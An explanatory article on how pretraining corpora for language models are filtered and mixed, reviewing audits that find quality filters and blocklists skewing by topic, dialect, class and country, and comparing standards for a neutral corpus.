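# Bias in Pretraining Data: Whether Text Selection Can Be Neutral and Whether Generative Models Tolerate Skewed Data

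## What pretraining data is and what "bias" means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a collection of text that now runs to trillions of words, most of it from public web pages. The web holds far more text than anyone trains on, and much of it is spam, boilerplate or duplicates. Developers therefore choose which documents to include and which to repeat during training. These choices, called curation, determine whose writing the model learns from.

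Arguments about curation tend to mix three questions: what selection does to the text it starts from, whether any selection could be neutral, and how far models tolerate a skewed selection. These questions are easier to separate once it is clear what training does with text and what people mean when they call data biased.

### Predicting the next word

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page for the public, illustrates next-word prediction with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The next word could be "right", "around" or "back". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights (the large set of numbers that determine its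 output) to make the word that actually follows in the text more probable.

The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the next word is "right", the error is about 0.5 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.6, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. A model does badly if it puts all its probability on the most likely word. Average error is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If six in ten such sentences in the corpus end in "right", the best probability to give "right" is 0.6. Training therefore pushes a model towards the frequencies of its corpus, whatever they are, which is why the make-up of the corpus matters.

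Pretraining is the first and longest stage of this process. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. It produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. OpenAI (2023) gives the example of asking the base version of GPT-4 to write a story about a princess. The model usually extends the request instead, perhaps by adding that the princess loves horses.

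Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. People write sample answers and rate the model's own answers, and developers train the model further on both, using far less text than in pretraining. Recent systems are still trained in these two stages. Anthropic, for example, describes its Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as pretrained on large datasets and then substantially post-trained. A slant in an assistant may come from either stage, so the assistant's behaviour alone is weak evidence about the pretraining corpus.

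A pretrained language model is a generative model, meaning that it learns the distribution of its training data and can produce new examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a model that has seen enough 19th-century romantic English poetry to both recognise new poems in that style and write them.

A supervised classifier has a narrower job than a generative model. It trains on labeled examples and learns to assign each new input one label from a fixed list. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained one to sort web pages into good and bad. They used about 400,000 documents, half of them labeled "good", and the classifier scores each new page by how closely it resembles the good half. They labeled documents by source instead of grading each one. Worked answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations counted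 as good, while a sample of ordinary web text supplied the other half. The classifier cannot write a web page, and it needs to learn only what distinguishes the two groups. The argument that generative models tolerate skewed data better than classifiers do starts from this difference.

### From web archive to corpus

Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts it at around 250 billion pages gathered since 2008, with three to five billion added each month. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the archive is not a random sample of the internet. It is already a selection, because its snapshots cover only part of what a crawling program can reach from a starting list of addresses,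 which volunteers first supplied in 2008.

Commercial developers describe the rest of their recipe only in outline. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its Claude Opus 5 model puts the text at more than ten trillion tokens and names Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, licensed datasets, machine-written text and "acquired physical texts" among the sources. It gives no proportions. For the actual steps one has to look at open projects, and *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is among the most detailed. Its developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. The order of operations varies a little between projects, but the steps are much the same everywhere:

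1. Text extraction. Software strips out a page's code and keeps the readable text. Even this affects the result: Li and colleagues raised a small model's average score on 22 test tasks from 20.7 to 24.1 by replacing Common Crawl's ready-made text with the output of a stricter extraction program.
2. Language identification. A small classifier guesses the language of each document. The Olmo developers kept only documents containing English.
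3. Rule-based cleaning. Blocklists remove spam and adult sites, and simple rules drop pages that are very short, very long, full of symbols or highly repetitive. Together with the language step, these rules cut the Olmo pool by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents.
4. Deduplication. Exact copies made up 67% of what remained. After removing those, then near-copies, then long passages that recur across pages, the developers had 9.7 billion documents.
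5. Quality scoring. A classifier of the kind described above scores every page. Li and colleagues kept the top tenth and discarded the rest. The Olmo developers sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, which gave them 480 bins to draw on at different rates.
6. Mixing. Developers decide how much each source contributes, and add material from outside the general web crawl, such as books, reference works, academic papers and computer code.

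The mixing step can reshape a corpus as much as any filter. For Olmo 3, the developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each did on a set of tests, and solved for the mixture with the best predicted result. Web pages made up 76.1% of the final tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. Li and colleagues tested an older recipe that takes 67% from Common Crawl and the rest from Wikipedia, books, academic papers, code and a question-and-answer site. Adding those sources improved models trained on loosely filtered web text but slightly hurt models trained on Li and colleagues' own heavily filtered text. Books and encyclopaedias therefore do not always raise the quality of a corpus, contrary to a common assumption.

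Albalak and colleagues describe the whole curation process as assigning each document the number of times it will appear in the corpus. That number is zero for most of the web. Filtering allows only zero or one, while mixing allows two or more.

How often it is zero depends on the recipe. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured this before testing whether large models need filtering at all. They ran standard filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl. Each figure below is a share of the unfiltered sample.

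| Filter | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Stop-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| English filter alone | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb recipe | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% |

The recipe for RefinedWeb, a 2023 corpus, combines the three filters above with several similar ones. DCLM-Baseline, which Li and colleagues built, adds deduplication and the quality classifier. The stop-word rule keeps a document only if words from a list of eight, such as "the", "of" and "with", appear at least twice. This criterion looks technical, but it removes well-written essays in Finnish as well as lists of keywords.

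The share of text kept is similarly small when counted in documents rather than tokens. Li and colleagues had 19.9% of documents left after rule-based cleaning, 13.7% after deduplication and 1.4% after quality scoring. The Olmo developers trained on 3.15 billion of their original web documents, or about one in eighty.

A large part of the loss is duplicates, and another large part comes from the decision to build an English model, so these numbers sound more drastic than they are. But the Olmo developers also left out about two thirds of the English pages that remained after deduplication. They chose these pages by topic and estimated quality, and it is much less settled what counts as quality than what counts as a duplicate.

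### Three things people call bias

In classical statistics, bias is the gap between a model's prediction and the truth. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) distinguishes this from the social sense of bias, a skew that disadvantages particular groups. This distinction is still too coarse for training data, where people use the word for at least three different complaints.

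One complaint is that the text sampled for a corpus doesn't match the population it is supposed to represent. This complaint makes sense only once someone has named the population, because a corpus can match the web but misrepresent the people who use it, or match web users but misrepresent humanity. So skew is a difference between the make-up of a corpus and a stated standard of comparison.

Bias can also refer to how a model portrays people. When a model stereotypes a group, insults it or leaves it out, researchers call the damage representational harm. This kind of bias is judged by the model's output, regardless of how the developers sampled the training data.

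Bias can also mean unequal results. A model may work well for some users and poorly for others, which Ziems and colleagues call a quality-of-service harm. They cite worse performance for speakers of non-standard dialects in tasks such as translation and question answering. Where employers or banks rely on a model, its errors can also affect who gets a job or a loan (an allocational harm). Scholars disagree on how to classify these harms. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, counts unequal performance as one form of representational harm. When discussing training data, it seems better to treat the kinds of bias separately, since each can occur without the others.

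Web pages with mathematical content made up about 0.4% of the tokens in the pool that the Olmo developers assembled, but 2.6% of the tokens in the final mix, roughly seven times their share of the pool. This is a large sampling skew relative to the pool, but it demeans nobody and doesn't necessarily leave any group of users worse off.

If nearly everyone in a country who wrote about a certain minority did so with contempt, a model trained on a perfect random sample of that country's text would learn the contempt, even though the sample had no skew. The model might still help a member of the minority with a tax form as competently as it helped anyone else.

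A corpus that is representative and free of insulting text can also produce unequal results. About one person in twenty thousand speaks Icelandic. If a corpus gave each language its exact share of speakers, only one token in twenty thousand would be Icelandic, and a model trained on it would probably write poor Icelandic because it had little to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists weaker performance in languages that are rarer in the training data as a limitation of current systems. A developer could help by including more Icelandic than its share, but this would make the sample less proportional. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions deliberately including languages with less text, such as Basque and Breton.

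These three kinds of bias often occur together. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) attributes much unequal performance to sampling: a model should be expected to process a group's language less accurately when that group supplies little of the training text. This is a causal claim about a common case, and evidence of one kind of bias does not by itself establish another.

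### Who is speaking, and what is said

A further distinction applies across all three. Let x be an input and y the output that should follow it. For a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token. A corpus can misrepresent how often each input occurs, P(x), what follows a given input, P(y | x), or both.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of outputs for a given input stays the same. For example, a corpus might contain too many sports pages and too few recipes, but the recipes are sound. Conditional shift is a change in the outputs for a given input. Mohri and colleagues give the example of a corpus that repeats "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough for the model to learn it. They hypothesize that language models are highly resistant to covariate shift and that the damage comes from conditional shift. If they are right,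 skew in who wrote the corpus should matter much less than skew in its claims about a given topic.

The two are harder to keep apart in text than the definitions suggest, because a document often does not reveal who wrote it. About nine in ten people live in the northern hemisphere. Suppose that in some corpus the figure is ninety-nine in a hundred, and that everyone writes truthfully about the weather. Only the mix of speakers has changed. Yet for the prompt "In July it is usually", the probability of "cold" falls from around 0.1 to around 0.01. With s standing for the kind of speaker, the reason is visible in the formula

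P(y | x) = Σ P(s | x) · P(y | x, s), summed over all s.

The last term, what each kind of speaker would write, is the same in both corpora. The term before it, how likely each kind of speaker is given the text so far, differs. If the prompt begins "Here in Melbourne", the text identifies the speaker, so P(s | x) is nearly the same for both corpora and the skew nearly disappears, provided the corpus holds enough southern writing to learn from. When the prompt doesn't identify the speaker, a skew in who is speaking can also skew what is said. Mohri and colleagues note the extreme case, the first token of a document, where the model has no earlier text from which to tell one kind of document from another.

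The same reasoning applies to falsehoods. If the claim about Copenhagen appears only on pages that are recognisably jokes, a sufficiently capable model can associate it with joke pages and still complete an encyclopaedia entry with "Paris". But if the claim appears on pages that look just like encyclopaedia entries, nothing in the text distinguishes it from the true statement, and the model can only predict each according to how often it appears.

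## Whose text web filters and book collections keep

Quality scoring is the curation step that depends most on someone's idea of good writing. Researchers have audited quality filters since 2021, mostly by running text of known origin through them and checking what they keep. They have looked less closely at books and reference works, although developers often repeat these during training and use them as the standard for what a filter should keep.

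### How a quality filter works

The best-studied filter is the one OpenAI built for GPT-3, its language model of 2020. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose reference texts. They took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of e-books called Books3, and OpenWebText, which gathers web pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes.
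2. Train a small classifier to tell the reference texts from ordinary web text. Theirs was a logistic regression, which gives each short word sequence a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. It separated the reference texts from 240 million words of Common Crawl with 91.7% accuracy.
3. Score every page in the pool. The score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the page came from the reference texts.
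4. Set a threshold and discard the pages below it. OpenAI used a softer version for GPT-3, sampling pages at random with better odds for higher scores.

The classifier learns which words are more common in the reference texts than on the web, without being given a definition of good writing. If encyclopaedias rarely use "I", a page that uses it gets a lower score.

Suppose that 90% of the pages in a pool come from community A and 10% from community B, and that a filter keeps 10% of A's pages and 4% of B's. Out of 1,000 pages, 90 of A's remain and 4 of B's. B's share has fallen from 10% to 4/94, or 4.3%. More generally, if B starts with share p and the filter keeps its pages at r times the rate of A's, B ends with

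pr / (pr + 1 − p).

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so keeping 50% of A and 20% of B would also leave B with 4.3%. But a stricter threshold usually makes the ratio more unequal. If the scores in both communities follow bell curves of the same width, and B's average is a little under half a standard deviation lower, a threshold that keeps 10% of A keeps about 4% of B, as in the example. A lenient threshold that keeps 90% of A keeps 79% of B, which leaves B with 8.9% of the corpus. A modest difference in average score can therefore greatly reduce B's share when a developer keeps only the top few per cent.

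### Topic, style and class

Gururangan and colleagues studied whose writing the GPT-3 filter would keep, using 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. They chose school newspapers because they could match each school to census data on the surrounding area. In a regression on 968 of the schools, the filter's average scores were higher for larger schools, for schools in more urban areas, and for schools in areas with more graduates or more expensive houses.

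Each effect is small. The average score rises by one percentage point with a 14-point increase in the urban share of the population, a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, or a doubling of house prices. But these advantages tend to occur together. By the same coefficients, a paper from a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points above one from a wholly rural county where 20% do and houses cost a quarter as much. All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Public schools also scored 1.5 points higher than private ones with the other factors held equal, which is not what we would expect if scores simply tracked wealth.

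The subject of an article made a much bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Pieces written in the first or second person scored 5 points lower, and pieces twice as long scored 9 points higher. The regression on schools doesn't control for topic, so part of the gap between rich and poor areas may come from what their student papers cover.

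The filter's scores also had little to do with other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones and found no significant difference. Across 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's score correlated only weakly with the examiners' grade (0.12) but was predicted very well by the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements oversell products scored about 70 points higher than essays on whether to travel in a group. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

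In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested filters on a broader range of text than school newspapers. They collected 10.3 million English-language websites that have an "about" page, used that page to work out the owner's interests, occupation and country, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Four of the filters identify English, one is a set of simple rules, and five compare a page with reference texts. The table shows how those five scored pages on different topics. If a filter's scores did not depend on topic, every topic would have 10% of its pages in the top-scoring tenth and 10% in the bottom tenth.

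| Reference texts | Topic most common in the top tenth | Topic most common in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Reddit-linked pages | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning services, 22% |
| Wikipedia, by predictability of wording | Law, 24% | Women's fashion, 24% |

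The last two rows use the same reference text, but their results differ. The first of the two comes from a classifier, and the second from a small language model that rates a page by how well it predicts the page's words. So the result depends on the method as well as the reference text.

The filter modelled on GPT-3's put 38% of news correspondents' pages in the top tenth of scores and 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth. In low-scoring occupations, pages that used more of the trade's vocabulary scored no better, or scored worse. A home inspector's page seems to score badly largely because it is about home inspection. A model trained on the filtered text therefore has less material to learn from on subjects such as damp and wiring.

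Only some of the expected class effects appeared. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five of these filters. Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better than individuals, since organisations can pay editors, but nearly every filter favoured individuals. The rule-based filter, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Countries' scores were not significantly related to their economic output.

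### Word lists and dialect

A blocklist is cruder than a classifier because it discards every document that contains a listed word, whatever the context. The builders of C4, a corpus drawn from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, used a public list of obscene words in this way. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with and without the list and found that it disproportionately removed text in African American English and text discussing LGBTQ+ identities.

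Their corpus sizes suggest that the list also removes long documents more often than short ones. It cut the number of documents from 395 million to 365 million (8%), but the number of tokens from 198 billion to 156 billion (21%). The discarded documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430. A long text has more chances to contain a listed word, so the list is more likely to remove a novel or a long interview than a product page.

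In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to label documents in twelve open corpora as African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar (as in "he be driving", for something he does habitually). The blocklist reduced the number of documents with this label in C4 from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, compared with 8% of documents overall. Across the corpora, the share of documents with this label ranged from 0.18% in a lightly filtered one to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that another classifier rates as educational.

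They then tested 16 newer filters on equal numbers of web texts labeled as African American Language and as White mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American texts lower scores. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as a reference text.

The labels are the weak point of this test. Native speakers checked a sample of the labeled C4 documents and found features of African American Language in only 45% of those with a classifier probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23% of those where the classifier was most confident. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The filter test used texts with a probability of at least 0.8, so a good part of its sample may have been keyword spam that any filter ought to discard, which makes the result of thirteen out of sixteen weaker evidence than it sounds. The evidence against the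 blocklist is somewhat better, because Deas and colleagues also searched for 17 individual grammatical constructions and found all of them less often after the blocklist was applied.

The remaining text can also misrepresent its supposed authors. Among the C4 texts in which the annotators saw features of the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The blocklist removed many offensive texts, as its users intended, but it also removed ordinary ones, and the imitations and song lyrics left behind are a poor basis for learning how people speak.

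Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested the C4 list again, along with a list of slurs and two toxicity classifiers, on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. The C4 list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The comparison includes only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the rates are useful for comparing what the filters flag, but are weak evidence of how often text about transgender people is removed from a corpus. This kind of bias depends on which words people put on the list. Because the slur list lacks vocabulary specific to transgender people, it flagged a smaller share of the sentences mentioning them (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%).

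Two annotators in the same study would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, including a sentence praising a film's drag-queen character. Both annotators were linguistics students, and the sample of 500 sentences deliberately included many on which the automated systems disagreed. The error rate on the web as a whole could therefore be quite different, though it is unlikely to be small.

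The same problem occurs outside text. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited a filter that keeps the 30% of image-caption pairs that a model called CLIP scores as the best matches. Some groups that were scarce in the raw pool lost a larger share of their pairs than common groups did, as community B does in the example above.

### Country and language

An English corpus can leave out much of the world's English. Dodge and colleagues sampled pages from C4 and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites rent servers abroad, so a server's location is a poor guide to the writer's, and the true gap is probably smaller.

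Lucy and colleagues avoided this problem by using the places that site owners mention. They still found that one widely used language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the difference comes from topic, since many of the East Asian sites sell industrial equipment, but Asian pages still scored lowest on all four identifiers after adjustment for topic and length. The identifiers sometimes misclassified English text containing foreign names as another language. Other pages did mix languages, for example by printing a Chinese translation under the English, and a filter that assigns one language to a whole document can remove such pages even though their English may be good.

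Most research on quality filters concerns English, which creates a different problem for multilingual corpora. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that classifiers derived from English ones perform as well as classifiers built for many languages from the start, and its experiments show no English-centred bias. However, scores shift for languages absent from the classifier's training, so a fixed threshold would keep too many pages in one language and too few in another.

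*propella-1* (2026) gives another reason to avoid a single threshold. It compares six European languages in FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus whose builders processed every language the same way, and finds that pages in different languages still differ in information density and in how commercial they are. A developer can adjust for this by filtering each language separately, for example by keeping the top tenth of each. That fixes the balance between languages but not within one, such as between Spanish from Madrid and Spanish from Guatemala. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which sorts FineWeb and FineWeb-2 by region and cultural topic, finds some text for every combination it checks, but more than a hundred times as much for some regions as for others.

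### Why filters raise test scores

Developers filter because models trained on filtered text do better on standard tests. This is a serious defence of filtering, because a more capable model for the same cost benefits most users, perhaps including those whose writing the filter discarded.

The gains depend on what the filter looks for. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a small open model, compares otherwise identical models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on the corpus that Li and colleagues filtered using Reddit explanations and worked answers. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, the educational corpus, scored higher on exam-style tests such as MMLU, while the one trained on the more conversational corpus scored higher on tests of everyday common sense. A mixture of 60% educational and 40% conversational text came close to the better score on most of the tests.

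There is little sign that filters help by letting test questions into the corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searches four corpora for overlaps with twelve tests, and for nine of the tests fewer than 0.3% of items match. The other three match FineWeb-Edu most, but the overlap is in encyclopaedic passages that accompany the questions and does not reveal the answers. Deas and colleagues raise a stronger objection, that standard tests are unlikely to contain African American Language. A filter could therefore remove all of it without lowering any score.

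Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The data-quality illusion*, tested the usual explanation for why the scores rise, which is that filtering brings the corpus closer to the reference texts. They trained models with 350 million parameters on ever smaller top fractions of a web corpus, using five different sets of reference texts. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. If the explanation were right, the models should also have become better at predicting the reference texts, but for four of the five sets they improved at first and then got worse. With two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference texts less well than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

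In an ideal model, the average prediction error on the reference texts is

H(reference) + KL(reference ‖ filtered corpus).

H is the unpredictability of the reference texts, which filtering the web doesn't change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the filtered corpus matches those texts. Rising error therefore means the filtered corpus is becoming less like the texts it is supposed to resemble.

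The reason lies in the score. With equal numbers of training examples from each side, the best possible classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where the two terms are the probabilities of such a page among the reference texts and on the web. A page gets a high score for being common in the reference texts relative to the web. Suppose plain explanations make up 20% of the reference texts and 10% of the web, while formal proofs make up 2% of the reference texts and 0.1% of the web. Explanations score 0.67 and proofs 0.95. A threshold of 0.9 keeps the proofs and discards all the explanations, although explanations are ten times as common in the reference texts.

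Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing one reference set of scientific papers and blogs into ten bands by score. As the filter became stricter, models improved on the top bands and got sharply worse on the bottom ones. The top bands also resembled the test questions most, which explains how test scores could rise while models matched the full reference set less well.

They also built corpora in which they had deliberately made some text worse by scrambling the order of its tokens. Models trained on cleaner text did better even at predicting the scrambled text. Corpora sorted by a quality filter showed no such pattern, which suggests that the filter's score measures similarity of style or subject more than general quality.

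*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a later version of the work for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, adds that training on filtered web text can beat training on the reference texts themselves, even when there are enough of them. So filtering helps largely by removing noise, not simply by finding more text like the reference texts. This supports filtering in general, but it undermines the inference that a low-scoring page is badly written. It also leaves open whether models would do just as well on the tests if the filter discarded fewer blogs and home inspectors' pages.

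### Source weights and books

After filtering, developers can still change the make-up of a corpus by training on some sources more often than others. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, gives the size of each source and its share of the 300 billion training tokens. Multiplying a source's share by 300 billion and dividing by its size gives the number of times the model was trained on it. For Wikipedia, which had 3 billion tokens and a 3% share, this is 0.03 × 300 / 3, or 3.

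| Source | Tokens available | Share of training | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 3.5 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 2.0 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.44 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.0 |

OpenAI's own figures for the last column differ in places. It gives 3.4 for Wikipedia and 2.9 for WebText2, and rounding could explain only the Wikipedia difference. On either figure for WebText2, a passage in it counted six to eight times as much in training as one in Common Crawl. A number below one means the model was not trained on some of the source. Training left out more than half of the filtered Common Crawl text, after the filter had already discarded most of the original.

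WebText2 made up 4% of the tokens available for training GPT-3 but 22% of the training mix. It is an expanded version of a corpus built from links on Reddit, and Gururangan and colleagues cite figures from 2016 in which 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. In OpenWebText, a public imitation of that corpus, 1% of the web domains supply 75% of the documents, and the largest sources are British and American news outlets. Reddit users in effect influenced GPT-3's training data twice, because the pages they linked to also served as examples of good text for the quality filter. Wikipedia and books were likewise used both as training text and as examples for the filter.

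Developers could restore a group's share of the tokens after filtering by giving its remaining pages more weight, but this wouldn't restore the variety of what its members wrote. In the earlier example, training on each of community B's 4 remaining pages 2.5 times would bring its share back to 10%, but the other 96 pages would still be missing.

OpenAI did not identify where Books1 or Books2 came from, though it trained on one of them more than four times as often as the other. Researchers have been able to examine a few other collections. BookCorpus, which Google used to train BERT, consists of 7,185 self-published novels, so it represents one part of amateur fiction more than books in general. Books3 appears to come from a pirated collection of hundreds of thousands of copyrighted e-books. In a preliminary analysis, Gururangan and colleagues found that its most common authors, including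 Danielle Steel, are British and American, especially writers of romance, mysteries and children's books. A developer who adds book collections hoping for scholarship may be adding a large amount of popular fiction.

Reference works have their own slant. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but a small number of people write most of it, and its editors are disproportionately male and urban. Of the ten people whom English Wikipedia mentions most, seven are US presidents, two are prominent figures in Christianity, and one is Queen Victoria, the only woman.

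### A corpus that stops in 1930

Selection by date is usually a side effect of selecting books, but Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, deliberately selected text by date. They trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including newspapers, books, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the cutoff because American works of that age are in the public domain.

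The model's answers reflect the text it was trained on. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answer describes a second world war as unlikely, but includes a warning about lingering hostility in Europe. This answer is reasonable given the corpus, and further training on the same text would not correct it.

To measure the effect of the corpus, Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, a corpus of modern web pages. The second model did better on average, but about half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, as one would expect if grammar and arithmetic have changed much less since 1930 than the answers to many factual questions.

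Part of the remaining gap may come from how pages were scanned rather than what people wrote, because older scanning software makes many errors. In controlled experiments, models trained on pre-1931 text with such errors learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same text. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. A group whose writing survives mainly on paper is therefore at a disadvantage even if a developer includes all of it. Better scanning would help, although Levine and colleagues found that modern AI-based scanners tend to insert modern facts.

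Some text from after the cutoff also gets into the training data, because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions. Levine and colleagues filtered for anachronisms, but talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Even a date cutoff is hard to enforce, so we should not expect much precision from less definite rules, such as those about quality or dialect.

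The text in talkie's corpus dates from 1831 to 1930, but the later decades probably dominate because publishing grew over the century. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, finds talkie only modestly good at imitating the style of a particular decade. When talkie imitates the nineteenth century, it tends to sound too modern.

Other groups have trained models with cutoffs from 1875 to 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of them by the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts it. For talkie's base model, which has a 1930 cutoff, text from after the cutoff takes 41% more bits than text from before it. A modern Llama model with a 2023 cutoff shows nearly the same increase, 42%, so old corpora are not unusual in this respect, though readers notice their cutoffs more.

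### Licences and opt-outs

The legal reason for talkie's cutoff applies to modern corpora too. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Models trained on it did better than models trained on earlier openly licensed collections. Its developers also filtered it for English and applied the quality classifier of Li and colleagues to its web pages, with a threshold low enough to remove only the noisiest text. The licence requirement is an additional filter that selects by who gives text away. Governments, academics, Wikipedia editors and programmers often do, while novelists and newspapers rarely do, at least until their copyright expires. A developer who relies on such text will tend to get old literature and recent technical writing, with less of the ordinary prose of the past ninety years.

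Opt-outs remove text that a developer would otherwise take. A site's owner can use a file on the site to ask web crawlers to stay away, and a developer who respects the request loses the whole site from future crawls, though copies may remain in older snapshots. The effect on the corpus depends on which sites opt out. The ten largest domains in OpenWebText, which include the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*, supply about 11% of its documents. If all ten opted out, a similar corpus would lose that share of its documents and much of its professional journalism.

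The loss would be even larger after quality filtering, since most of these filters keep news pages at the highest rates. A developer could make up the volume by lowering the threshold to admit more blogs and shop pages, which would let in some of the writers the filters had excluded. It could also pay the publishers for a licence, but that would keep journalism only from publishers large enough to negotiate. A local paper that had opted out would probably be missing.

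## Can a choice of training text be neutral?

Filters, source weights, licences and opt-outs all change whose writing a model learns from. Whether a developer could choose text without favouring anyone is hard to answer because people who want a neutral corpus have different standards for neutrality, and can reach very different judgements about the same pool of pages.

### Five standards for one pool

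The earlier example had a pool of 1,000 pages, 900 from community A and 100 from community B, and a filter that kept 10% of A's pages and 4% of B's. If B makes up 40% of the population and A the other 60%, B's members publish a sixth as many pages per person as A's do.

| Standard | What the developer does | B's share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Take the crawl as it is | Uses all 1,000 pages once | 10% |
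| Apply one rule to all pages | Keeps every page above the filter's threshold | 4.3% |
| Match the population | Uses each of B's pages six times | 40% |
| Give each side equal space | Uses each of B's pages nine times | 50% |
| Weight by accuracy | Uses accurate pages more often | No figure until someone judges accuracy |

Applying one rule to every page seems fair because the filter has no information about who wrote a page. But B's share of the text is then about a ninth of its share of the population. The developer could instead match A's and B's shares of the text to their shares of the population, but that requires either repeating B's pages or discarding five sixths of A's. If the developer filters first, each of B's four remaining pages has to appear 15 times.

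Equal space makes sense only if A and B are the two sides of a dispute. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, describes neutral writing in a similar way, as laying out all sides of a disputed question without implying that any of them is right. American broadcasters worked under a comparable rule for almost 40 years. As *AI's Political Architecture* recounts, the Fairness Doctrine of 1949 required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Many people believe that it led stations to avoid controversy, and critics of neutrality in news complained of equal time for fringe views. B's equal share can also change without anyone in B changing their mind, because it depends on how one counts sides. If A splits into two camps, B's share drops from a half to a third.

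Weighting by accuracy avoids false balance, but the developer still has to choose the weights. If the developer judges that B's pages deserve r times the weight of A's, B's share of the corpus is 0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9), the same formula as for a filter. That share is 18% if r is 2 and 5% if r is one half, and the developer could get any share between 0 and 100% by changing r.

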